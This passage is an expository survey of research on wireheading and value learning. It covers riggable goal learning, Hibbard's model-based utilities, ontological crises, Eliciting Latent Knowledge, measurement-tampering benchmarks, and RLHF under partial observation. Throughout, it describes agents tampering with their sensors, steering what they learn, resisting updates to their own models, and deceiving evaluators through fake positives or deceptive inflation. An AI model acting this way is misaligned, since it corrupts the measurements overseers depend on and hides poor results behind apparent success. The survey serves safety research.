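The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains this with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone assigns equal probability to its customer being at home and at work, and it can check before delivering. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. The expected value is then 0.5 if the drone guesses and 0.9 if it checks first. But if the drone scored the plan using its current half-and-half mixture of goals, either destination would be worth 0.5 even after checking, so checking would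 only lower the score by 0.1. The drone therefore has to score each future with the probabilities it would have in that future.

The value learner and the hedonistic agent both judge futures by a later utility function, but the value learner's rule for updating its goals, P(U | h), is fixed. Overwriting a chip does not change this rule, and it counts as evidence for a new goal only if the designer wrote the rule that way.

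The inner sum in the formula gives a single number for each history, so a value learner is an observation-utility agent with one complicated history utility. The difficulty now lies in the rule for evidence. If the evidence comes from people, the agent may gain by influencing them. The essay suggests imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would have positive expected utility for the agent, something is wrong with the design.

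### Steering what is learned

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warned that an agent that updates its values while it works has many opportunities to let its current values affect the update. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal example in which a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker's goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor's yields 1.

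Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. Even if asking her lowers the score by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. It does this although asking the father would score higher under both of the goals it was supposed to be learning about.

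Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might learn, is the same for every policy. They prove that an agent that maximises its expected reward under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like the child's.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one chess example, a coin toss determines whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, and it is much easier to lose a chess game on purpose than to win one.

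The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. If the child knows that its parents agree but not what they think, asking either of them only reveals the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example in a grid world with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent could walk to money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its score by 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal. In one condition, both parents were certain to say "doctor". But the agent's learning process counted an answer only after the agent had asked, even if the answer was predictable. Before asking, the agent therefore gave each goal a weight of one half, which made the money worth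 5. It learned to go straight to the money without asking. This earned 4.9 by its own scoring but −0.1 by the correct goal, when it could have earned 0.9.

### Keeping the evidence honest

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict which actions a value learner may take. Their agent treats its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function. They show that without the restriction, the agent values actions exactly as a reward maximiser does, so it has the same incentive to tamper with the signal.

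For each state that an action might lead to, their constraint compares the probability of receiving each reward there with the probability that the state deserves that reward, given what the agent believes about the true utility. The agent may take the action only if the two probabilities match. If the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 after covering the sensor, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that this state deserves 1, the constraint rules out covering the sensor.

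Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your beliefs about what is in the fridge, but deciding to look should not. If you plan to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you can predict that you will see milk without learning anything about the fridge. Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the two predictions to match whenever the agent has not tampered, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct such beliefs robustly.

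Armstrong and colleagues instead use a counterfactual. An instruction to maximise the reward that somebody *will* write in an envelope within the hour is highly riggable, because the agent can write it. The instruction becomes uninfluenceable if it refers to what somebody *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on, since nothing the agent writes now affects that. In the grid world, the counterfactual agent maximised whatever goal the mother would have named if it had walked straight to her. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it went directly to the stethoscope and earned the 0.9.

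Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it in the counterfactual world. An agent could instead learn the intended goal directly from people's feedback, but then the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the goal, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this from data. Either kind of agent might also seek information by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

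Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers must settle a lot in advance. Even "do what the mother would say" requires a definition of "mother", and the agent can use only its observations to work out who she is.

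## Can the goal refer to the agent's model of the world instead?

People often care about things they can't currently see. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting and reasonably happy. He bases this on a mental model built from past observations. Watching a film on television doesn't distort the model, because he knows that films are make-believe. Hibbard proposed designing agents the same way, so that they score the state of the world they infer rather than the observations they receive.

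### Inferring a model, then scoring it

The agent begins by inferring a model q from its history h:

q = the program that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

A model here is a program, possibly random, that takes in actions, outputs observations, and passes through hidden states. P(h | q) is the probability that the program q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h. The prior ρ(q) halves with each extra bit of program length. In Hibbard's smallest example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin produces the same sequence with probability 0.125. After these three observations, an agent would prefer the coin if its program were even one bit shorter.

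The agent then computes the utility of the history from the hidden states of that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of hidden states over the same steps as h, and P(z | h, q) is the probability that the model went through that sequence, given the actions and observations in h. The last term, u_q(h, z), is the score, between 0 and 1, for that sequence together with the history. So the utility of a history is the average score of the hidden sequences that could have produced it, weighted by their probability.

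For the apricot agent, the hidden state would include what is on the plate and what is on the lens. With a good model, each history gets the same score as it does under Armstrong's average over worlds, and u(h) is still a history utility. But the designer no longer has to supply beliefs about tape and photographs, because the agent learns them.

### Guessing a variable that no sensor shows

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, r takes the value that s had one step earlier, and v takes the value that r had. The new s is 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.01 per step, a disturbance flips the new s. If the variables are all 0, they stay that way until the next disturbance. Otherwise they run through a cycle of seven combinations:

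| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has one sensor for s and one for v. It can override both sensors and choose what they show, which gives it a simple delusion box. Its actions don't affect s, r or v themselves. At each step it names a value. Its utility is 1 if that value equals r, which neither sensor measures, and 0 otherwise.

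The agent doesn't start with a model, so it first explores during a training period. It can work out that a third variable exists because the sensors show the same pair of values at steps 1 and 4 but different pairs at the steps that follow. If it overrides the sensors for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been without the override, so something other than the sensors must record the position in the sequence. Hibbard argues that the true rules are the shortest that fit. He checked this with a small program that tested 1,458 candidates, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence.

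Once the agent has this model, it does worse if it overrides its sensors. While it observes s, it can name r without error, because r always equals the value that the sensor for s showed one step earlier. (Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts its accuracy at 0.99, but his equations allow perfect accuracy.) If it overrides its sensors for one step, it has to infer the missing value from the cycle. There is a 0.01 chance that a disturbance flipped that value, so the expected value of its next answer falls from 1 to 0.99.

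The longer the agent is blind, the less reliable its answers become. The chance of no disturbance is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 over ten steps and about 0.37 over a hundred. An unseen disturbance makes the agent's count wrong at four of every seven steps, though a later disturbance can change this. Under Hibbard's rules, the agent's next answer is right with probability 0.94 after ten blind steps and 0.66 after a hundred. The probability eventually falls to 0.5, the same as guessing.

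The agent gets nothing in return for this loss, since its utility depends on r and the override affects only the sensors, so it leaves the override alone. Cohen and Hutter's agent learns from its paper test that it can raise its own reward, while Hibbard's agent learns only that its sensors can be wrong.

In the second example, the sensor does show the target. A variable s keeps its value for four steps, then takes a random new one, and the agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If the agent watches the sensor, it predicts correctly at three steps out of four and guesses at the other, averaging 0.875. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it averages 0.5. This example is closer to the apricot designer's situation, where the camera normally shows what is on the plate.

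### Does the agent have to keep looking?

Hibbard concludes from the two examples that agents of this kind need accurate estimates of hidden variables to maximise utility, so they need to keep observing. He acknowledges that he has shown this only by example, with no proof for a broad class of agents. He also points out that agents would lose this reason to keep observing in a deterministic world. Without disturbances, the agent in the first example could learn the cycle once and then keep track of it by counting, without observing it again. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

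This reply may not be enough, because in both examples the agent earns utility by *knowing* something. The apricot agent's utility depends on what is on the plate, so an observation helps it only if it could change what the agent does next. Suppose the agent has two attempts to put exactly one apricot on the plate, each with a 0.9 chance of success. If it checks the plate after the first attempt, it can try again after a failure, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If it covers the lens instead, it can't tell whether to try again, and its best choice is to stop, which leaves its probability of success at 0.9. After the second attempt it has no decisions left, so it loses nothing by covering the lens, even in a random world.

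The agent also gains nothing by covering the lens. With the right model and the right target, a model-based utility removes the incentive to fake observations in both deterministic and random worlds. Whether the agent also has a reason to protect its camera depends on the task. This would matter if the designer planned to use the same camera to check the agent's work.

### Rewarding beliefs, or scoring whole programs

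One of the remedies Everitt and colleagues give for input tampering is to compute the reward from the agent's belief state, an idea they credit to Hibbard. The agent then uses its observations only to keep its beliefs accurate.

In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, but if it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes vanish and its view is clear again. Tracking the positions of the real diamonds can therefore help a model predict observations, because the agent may see them again. If the fakes were permanent, the real diamonds would not affect any later observation, and a model that stopped tracking them would predict just as well. Everitt and colleagues state that, in general, representing progress on a task can help a model predict observations only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

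A belief state is also a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. As with its reward function, an agent that foresees this may have an incentive to prevent changes to its model, including improvements, unless it plans as if it will always use the current model.

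Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misreads. For example, if the function rewards a number that is high for both apricots and wax fruit, the agent can put wax fruit on the plate while knowing that it is wax.

Alex Mennen avoids belief states altogether in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. Mennen replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility U(q, a₁ … aₘ), which may depend on anything that happens inside a program q when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ. A course of actions and observations contributes

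Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q) U(q, a₁ … aₘ)

where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits and the sum covers the programs that would produce those observations. The agent then plans ahead as AIXI does. Observations matter only as evidence about which program is running.

Mennen claims that this agent is in no danger of wireheading. That seems right if U depends on the plate, but if U depends only on the program's output, the agent would tamper with its inputs as AIXI does. Mennen writes that U only has to compute everything that happens in a program and decide how desirable it is. This is difficult, because U has to recognise an apricot in every possible program, however the program represents it.

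Mennen's agent keeps every program that fits its observations, while Hibbard's keeps only the most probable one. Suppose two programs remain. The first has probability 0.6 and says there is an apricot on the plate. The second has probability 0.4 and says the camera is showing a recording. Mennen's agent values the situation at 0.6 and may spend effort on a closer look. Hibbard's agent adopts the first program, values the situation at 1, and has no reason to check.

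Mennen also requires U to be bounded and, if the future is endless, continuous in much the same sense as Wyeth and Hutter's utilities. If U is not continuous, Mennen proposes instead that the agent choose at the start a policy whose value is within a tiny margin of the best achievable, and follow it forever.

### Naming the target before the model exists

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so there is no variable yet for the function to refer to. For Hibbard, whether the designer can get around this depends on how much they know about the environment. In chess, the designer can program the complete model and write the utility in terms of it. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility is impossible. Designers have partial knowledge of the physical world, and for this case Hibbard proposes *specifications*,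 descriptions that the agent matches to structures in its model once it has one. These might be text, images, sound recordings or tables of numbers. His example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", where the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and doesn't discuss how they would work. The match can fail because nothing in the model fits the description or because several things do. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps exploring in the hope of finding a match. In his first example, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", which worked because the model contained exactly one such variable.

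Hibbard replies that every kind of goal needs some prior knowledge. A designer who knew nothing about the environment could not write a sensible function of observations either. Even a designer who relies on an external reward signal assumes that the environment provides accurate information about what the agent should do, which is already significant knowledge.

The reply is fair, but the amount of knowledge needed may differ. Suppose the designer specifies the target with pictures of apricots. The agent's model may contain one variable for the fruit on the plate and another for an apricot shape in the camera's view, and the pictures could match the second variable at least as well as the first. If the agent used the second, its goal would be about its camera, even if its model of the room were excellent. Labelled examples might help, but the designer would still need some reason to expect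 the agent to use the variable for the fruit.

### When a better model has no place for the goal

Even a successful match can stop working when the agent revises its model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer specified in terms of moving atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics. Atoms are not fundamental in its new model and may not appear in it at all, so the old utility function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. Defining utility on percepts would avoid the crisis, since the possible percepts stay the same. De Blanc rejects this option because builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only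 a proxy for them.

His solution is to translate. A map φ gives, for each state x of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state y of the old one. The new state then inherits the average utility of its counterparts:

new utility of x = Σ_y φ(y | x) × old utility of y

To find φ, the agent also needs a map in the other direction. The agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The maps are good if the result nearly matches the new model's direct prediction and if the two models also predict the same sensor readings. The agent runs the same test starting from the old model, and chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy.

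De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, then discovers there are five. The agent can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. De Blanc's search method found several solutions, and he kept the best from ten runs. In that solution, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell corresponds about half to the old second cell and half to the old third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same mapping would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

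He calls the method ad hoc. It works only if the models have finitely many states and the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because a sensor reports the right end directly in both models.

The translation can also preserve old mistakes. Suppose the old model had a single state for "apricot on the plate" and the new one has separate states for real and wax apricots. If the two behave alike in nearly every way the old model could represent, both new states map to the old one, and the translated goal assigns full utility to wax fruit even though the agent can now tell it from real fruit.

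### Could the agent choose a flattering model?

Hibbard's formula for choosing a model prevents an agent that scores its own model from doing well by adopting one in which all is well. Each model is a program, and the agent chooses it by its length and its fit with past observations. Utility plays no part in the choice, and the agent can't change what it has already observed.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes one agent that only observes and reports a model, and a second agent that later acts on it. The observing agent needs data that includes actions, so many helper agents act in its place, each communicating with just one person. He proves that the observing agent can't do better by reporting a false model, because the history it has to explain is already complete.

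The proof doesn't cover the agent that acts. If that agent keeps updating its model, its actions affect the data used in later updates. Hibbard also points out a conflict within the agent. Its utility function is only approximate because its model is, and updating the model should improve the utility function. But an agent that plans with its current utility function may calculate that it would do better by removing the updates from its own program. The two-stage design reduces this problem by letting the designers decide how long the agent learns before anything acts on the model.

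The protection also depends on the implementation. Hibbard notes that no known algorithm finds the best program, so a real agent would have to settle for a good one. If its designers used a single training process both to make the model accurate and to raise the agent's utility, utility would influence the model after all.

An honest mistake in the agent's model can do as much damage as a flattering distortion. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines modeling a pistol on the table as a hair dryer. He might then shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

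### Facts that no experiment can reveal

Suppose an agent's goal is to have an apricot in a sealed box. One button on the box keeps an apricot in and the other keeps it out, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and nothing outside the box ever depends on what is inside. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay by Vanessa Kosoy, uses an abstract version of this case to show that some goals about hidden states are impossible to learn, even if the agent can't make any irreversible mistakes.

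If the agent starts out undecided, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that knew what the buttons did would get 1. The difference, called regret, stays at 0.5 per step forever. Converting the goal into a history score hides this problem, because every history then scores 0.5 per step. Even an agent that knew what the buttons did would score no higher, so the regret drops to zero although the first agent still doesn't know what is in the box.

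Kosoy's remedy is to let the reward depend only on differences that some observation could reveal. She defines an *instrumental state* by the probabilities of the observations that would follow each possible course of action. Two situations that match on all these probabilities are the same instrumental state and earn the same reward. An apricot under a clear lens and an empty plate behind a photograph produce the same picture, but they are different instrumental states as long as the agent could peel off the tape and look.

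The reward has to be continuous, and a random mixture of two states has to earn the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Kosoy proves that for any such reward, the agent could run an experiment whose result equals, on average, the reward of the state it was in when the experiment began. Running the experiment may interfere with the goal. In her example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the shape. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and open it only occasionally to learn which levers work.

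This approach also avoids de Blanc's translation problem. Any model that predicts observations gives the probabilities that make up an instrumental state, so the reward still applies after the agent replaces its model. But the designer still has to express the goal in terms of these probabilities, and Kosoy leaves open how to do this for a goal stated in a particular ontology.

She also proves a bound on regret for agents that see which state they are in but don't know what it means. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can tell the metals apart by sight, but has to weigh some balls to find out which metal is heavier. The bound assumes that no action is irreversible and that the agent's experiments, such as weighing balls, don't take too long on average.

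The agent's death violates the first assumption and causes a further problem. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet with its own body to save someone's life. But if every observation after the robot's destruction is the same, "destroyed, person alive" and "destroyed, person dead" are one instrumental state, so the reward must be the same for both. Kosoy suggested that an outside adviser could guide the agent past such traps, but had not proved that this would work.

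Her theorem also creates a problem for the apricot designer, because if a reward equals the average result of some experiment, anything that would fool the experiment earns the reward. A wax apricot passes the test "uncover the lens and look", though it fails a test that includes cutting the fruit open. A better test rules out more fakes, but no test can rule out a fake that would pass every test the agent could run. If the agent could lock itself permanently into a perfect simulation of the room, the simulated apricot would earn the same reward as a real one.

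### When the reward exists but the agent can't see it

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies a more practical case, in which an agent may need to ask a person for feedback or switch on a monitoring system. The environment generates a reward at every step, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. When the agent doesn't see the reward, it receives the symbol ⊥ instead of a number.

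An unseen reward is different from a reward of zero. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but its goal is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

Standard exploration methods can fail here. Many are optimistic, meaning the agent assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the closer one. It never sees the reward, so it never corrects the assumption. To learn the best policy, it would first have to press the button,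 an action that isn't part of that policy. The paper presents an exploration method that converges on the best policy even though some rewards are hidden.

No method can help if the reward never becomes visible, a case Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) call hopeless in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. If only some outcomes are permanently hidden, the agent needs a rule for handling them, and Kazemipour and colleagues use a pessimistic one. In their example, the agent can never observe what happens when it goes left. After enough attempts, it assumes the worst possible outcome, a snake, and stops going left, even if there is no snake.

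If covering the lens hid the reward, pessimism would give the apricot agent a reason to keep the lens clear, since the agent would assume the worst about the plate. But pessimism would also stop the malaria donor from giving, because she will never see the life she saves. It also wouldn't prevent the agent from taping up the photograph. The monitor in the coin example either shows the true reward or shows nothing, whereas the photograph produces a reward that nobody would give if they could see the plate.

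## How could an agent learn which hidden fact its training observations stand for?

A utility function over the agent's learned model has to refer to the right part of that model. Hibbard assumed that some algorithm would find that part from a description. Designers could also try showing the agent many scenes, each labeled "apricot" or "no apricot", and letting a learning algorithm infer what the labels stand for.

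*Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses strawberries to explain how this can go wrong. When a teacher shows a strawberry to an AI's webcam, the teacher means the object that helped cause the image, but the AI may instead learn that a strawberry is a certain arrangement of pixels.

He also describes a toy test. The algorithm must have a causal model of its environment and be able to learn concepts about anything in that model, including its own sense data. It must also learn and pursue a goal, and be able to spoof its senses or make fake objects. It passes if it pursues only the goal about the cause of its sense data, even when it could fool itself instead.

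### A sandwich, a rock and a delusion box

The research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) poses the same problem for a system that should put food in a room. Its designers might place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good. If the system can make an object that fools the camera, the scale and the person in the room, the training data do not distinguish that object from a sandwich.

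They sketch one possible approach. The designers put a real sandwich in the room and note which state G the agent's model infers. A function φ then compresses each model state S into a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state is higher the closer it is to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

The result depends on which information φ keeps. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing a φ that helps to predict future observations. Suppose the agent puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The current readings match those from a real sandwich, but moving the camera would show that the picture is only paper. A φ that is good for prediction therefore has to distinguish between the two situations.

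Like Kosoy's experiments, this fails if the agent replaces its sensors with a delusion box that simulates the room perfectly. φ may then place the simulation right next to G.

Taylor and colleagues suggest considering the past as well. Just before it entered the simulation, the agent could still have looked at the real room, so φ should place that moment far from G. If φ can change only slowly from one step to the next, it must also place the first moment of the simulation far from G. For example, suppose φ is a single number, G is at 0, the moment before the simulation is at 10, and φ can change by at most 1 per step. The simulation then starts at 9 or higher. But if the agent stays inside, φ could reach 0 ten steps after the last real moment, so limiting how fast φ changes may only delay the reward for the delusion box. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as something to formalise and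 test, not as a solution.

### The labelling hypothesis

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers three ways to teach an agent to build bridges. One is to train a classifier on camera pictures, but the agent can fool the classifier with a video of a bridge.

Another approach is to separate learning about the world from learning the goal. The agent learns a model of the world purely by predicting its observations, and a classifier learns which states of that model contain a finished bridge. If the agent later thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier may reject the plan because it doesn't involve building a bridge, even if the designers didn't foresee the trick. This approach can also cope with the ontological crises that de Blanc described. When the agent revises its model, it retrains the classifier on the original examples, so it doesn't need to translate its goal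 from the old model into the new one.

However, people have to label those examples, and a good model of the world includes the people and their labels. The classifier could therefore learn the concept "a person labelled this situation as a bridge". Demski means this literally, so the concept covers only the situations that people recorded and labelled for this system, not everything they would call a bridge. It agrees with every label by definition, so the intended concept can fit the labels no better.

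The intended concept will often fit the labels less well than the labelling concept, because people make mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes for the apricot agent and mistake wax fruit for real fruit in 10 of them. The intended concept matches 990 of the labels, while the labelling concept matches all 1,000.

A preference for simple concepts could help. "An apricot is on the plate" may well have a shorter description than a concept involving people and a file of labels. Suppose it is 500 bits shorter, and each extra bit halves a concept's prior probability, as in Hibbard's formula. If every label is correct, the intended concept keeps this advantage however many labels the agent sees. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the intended concept can account for the mistakes only as noise, so it fits the data worse than a concept that predicts every label, by about 0.08 bits per label. This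 cancels the 500-bit advantage after about 6,200 labels, and further labels favour the wrong concept.

More negative examples would not solve this. To separate the two concepts, the designers would need a scene that contains an apricot but is labeled "no apricot", or the reverse. That scene would teach the classifier that the intended concept is wrong. Demski points out that nobody can label the same example both positive and negative.

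Ordinary ambiguity in training data is easier to resolve. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a neural network that the US army built to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness. An active learner, which requests labels for examples where its remaining hypotheses disagree, could request one for an American tank in sunshine, and the answer would rule out brightness. It can't rule out the labelling concept this way, because any answer is a new label and so fits that concept.

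A commenter on Demski's essay worried that an agent with a concept of this kind would create stimuli that could hack a person's brain. With the literal version, the agent might try to get more entries marked "apricot" into the training file. The argument shows that the labels don't rule out either concept, though not that a real network would learn one. The designers are therefore relying on the learner to prefer the intended concept for some other reason.

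### Asking people about imaginary scenes

Demski's remaining approach has people evaluate the agent's hypotheses. For example, they could classify made-up scenes, including some set in worlds without people. If an apricot lies on a plate in such a world, the intended concept applies but the labelling concept does not, because nobody there has labelled anything. If a real person says the scene contains an apricot, that is evidence against the labelling concept.

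For this to work, the learner must judge each scene only by what is in it. If its concepts can also refer to the real people who answer the questions, "whatever they said about this scene" will fit the new answers too. People must also understand the scenes, which come from the agent's model. That model may not describe the world in terms of plates and fruit, so somebody first has to work out how to explain it to people. Demski suspects that agents should perhaps learn what a person would want them to do in each situation, instead of a utility function, but notes that this would also require explaining the model.

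*Half-baked idea*, a forum post that asks readers for objections, proposes a way to do without labels. An agent watches a room full of animals through a camera, and its designers describe roughly how animals move and how large they are. The agent then looks for the world model that contains the most objects fitting this description. A model of the wider world contains many more animals than a model of the camera's screen, which includes only the few in view. But a model could also score well by including animals that don't exist, so the agent needs a limit on complexity, which the post doesn't supply. One commenter objected that the agent might apply the description to atoms or individual cells.

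### Reporting the truth or reporting what a person would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu restated the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Suppose a network has learned to predict what the camera will show, and its internal state contains information about what is really on the plate. Its designers want to train a reporter, a component that reads this internal state and answers "Is there an apricot on the plate?" The reporter could learn to answer from the network's information about the plate, or it could learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe and say that.

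| Scene | Person's answer in training | Reporter of the truth | Reporter of human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot, clear lens | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty plate, clear lens | no | no | no |
| Photograph over the lens, and the person notices the tape | no | no | no |
| Photograph over the lens, and the person doesn't notice | yes | no | yes |

The two reporters disagree only in the last scene, where the wrong one matches the training answer. If the designers leave out every scene that might fool a person, the reporters get identical scores. Unlike the labelling concept, a reporter of human belief doesn't depend on a particular training file. It carries over naturally to new scenes, where it would give reassuring answers exactly when people most need a correction.

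According to *When Your AIs Deceive You*, people who see only part of what happens would need to query an AI's latent knowledge to give accurate feedback, and nobody had yet worked out how to do this. The paper adds that designers would have to translate the network's concepts into human ones. The same obstacle applies to Demski's imaginary scenes.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test whether a language model's own knowledge could reveal measurement tampering, which occurs when an AI manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden truth.

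In the "trusted" examples, the measurements always match the truth. In some "untrusted" examples, all the measurements are positive although the truth is negative. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives. The learner gets the texts and measurements but never sees the truth for untrusted examples. In practice, trusted examples might come from early in training, when an AI imitates people and its overseers still understand what it is doing.

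| Dataset | Hidden truth | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether a diamond is still in the vault after a short program has run | the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond |
| Generated stories | whether an AI in a story will really make its profit target | what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions |
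| Text properties | whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and references to a film |
| Function correctness | whether a program is correct | the results of its test cases |

The diamond dataset takes its theme from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In each program, a robber and a protector take turns changing a vault. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already replaced the functions that report the shine and print the description, so all three measurements are positive. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

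Roger and colleagues trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to turn these models into detectors of the truth. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The simplest approach was to train on trusted examples and hope that the model had learned the intended concept. A more elaborate one used disagreements between measurements, such as a passed hardness test and a failed shine test, which may mean that an attempt at tampering only partly worked. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to distinguish these cases from trusted examples, then used the probe to look for tampering in cases where every measurement was positive. Another approach removed the information about whether all the measurements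 were positive from the activations, then trained a probe on the trusted examples, in the hope that the probe would have to rely on the truth instead.

The results varied widely between datasets. On the diamonds, four techniques beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's summary table, they also came close to a detector trained on the hidden truth, but according to its discussion of results, they did not. On the stories, a detector trained on the truth was nearly perfect, and even the best technique, the probe for disagreements, fell well short of it. Probes trained on trusted stories did worse than guessing, so the concept they learned from easy stories favoured the fakes. On text properties, the probe for disagreements was notably better than the baselines but still far worse than a detector trained on the truth. On function correctness, no technique made much progress, and the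 simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods.

The stories give the clearest evidence on the learning problem. A model could learn the right concept from true labels, but it did not learn it from labels that were accurate only on easy cases. However, no AI did any tampering in these experiments, because the researchers wrote it into the programs by hand and had GPT-4 write the stories. A technique that recognises odd-looking programs might do well in the diamond experiments and still miss deliberate tampering. The probe for disagreements also has to learn from failed tampering attempts, and a capable AI might not leave any.

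### When the evaluator also sees only observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* works out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's comparisons of recorded behaviour, goes wrong when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. Write s for a full sequence of world states, G(s) for its true value to the evaluator, and o for what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator believes that s happened with probability B(s | o), and judges the recording by its average value under that belief:

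apparent value of o = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

The evaluator usually prefers the recording with the higher apparent value, and makes more mistakes when the two values are close. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent value instead of the true one. It then trains the AI to do whatever looks best to the evaluator.

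The paper defines two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation:* the evaluator overestimates the AI's results by more on average, and the apparent value is higher.
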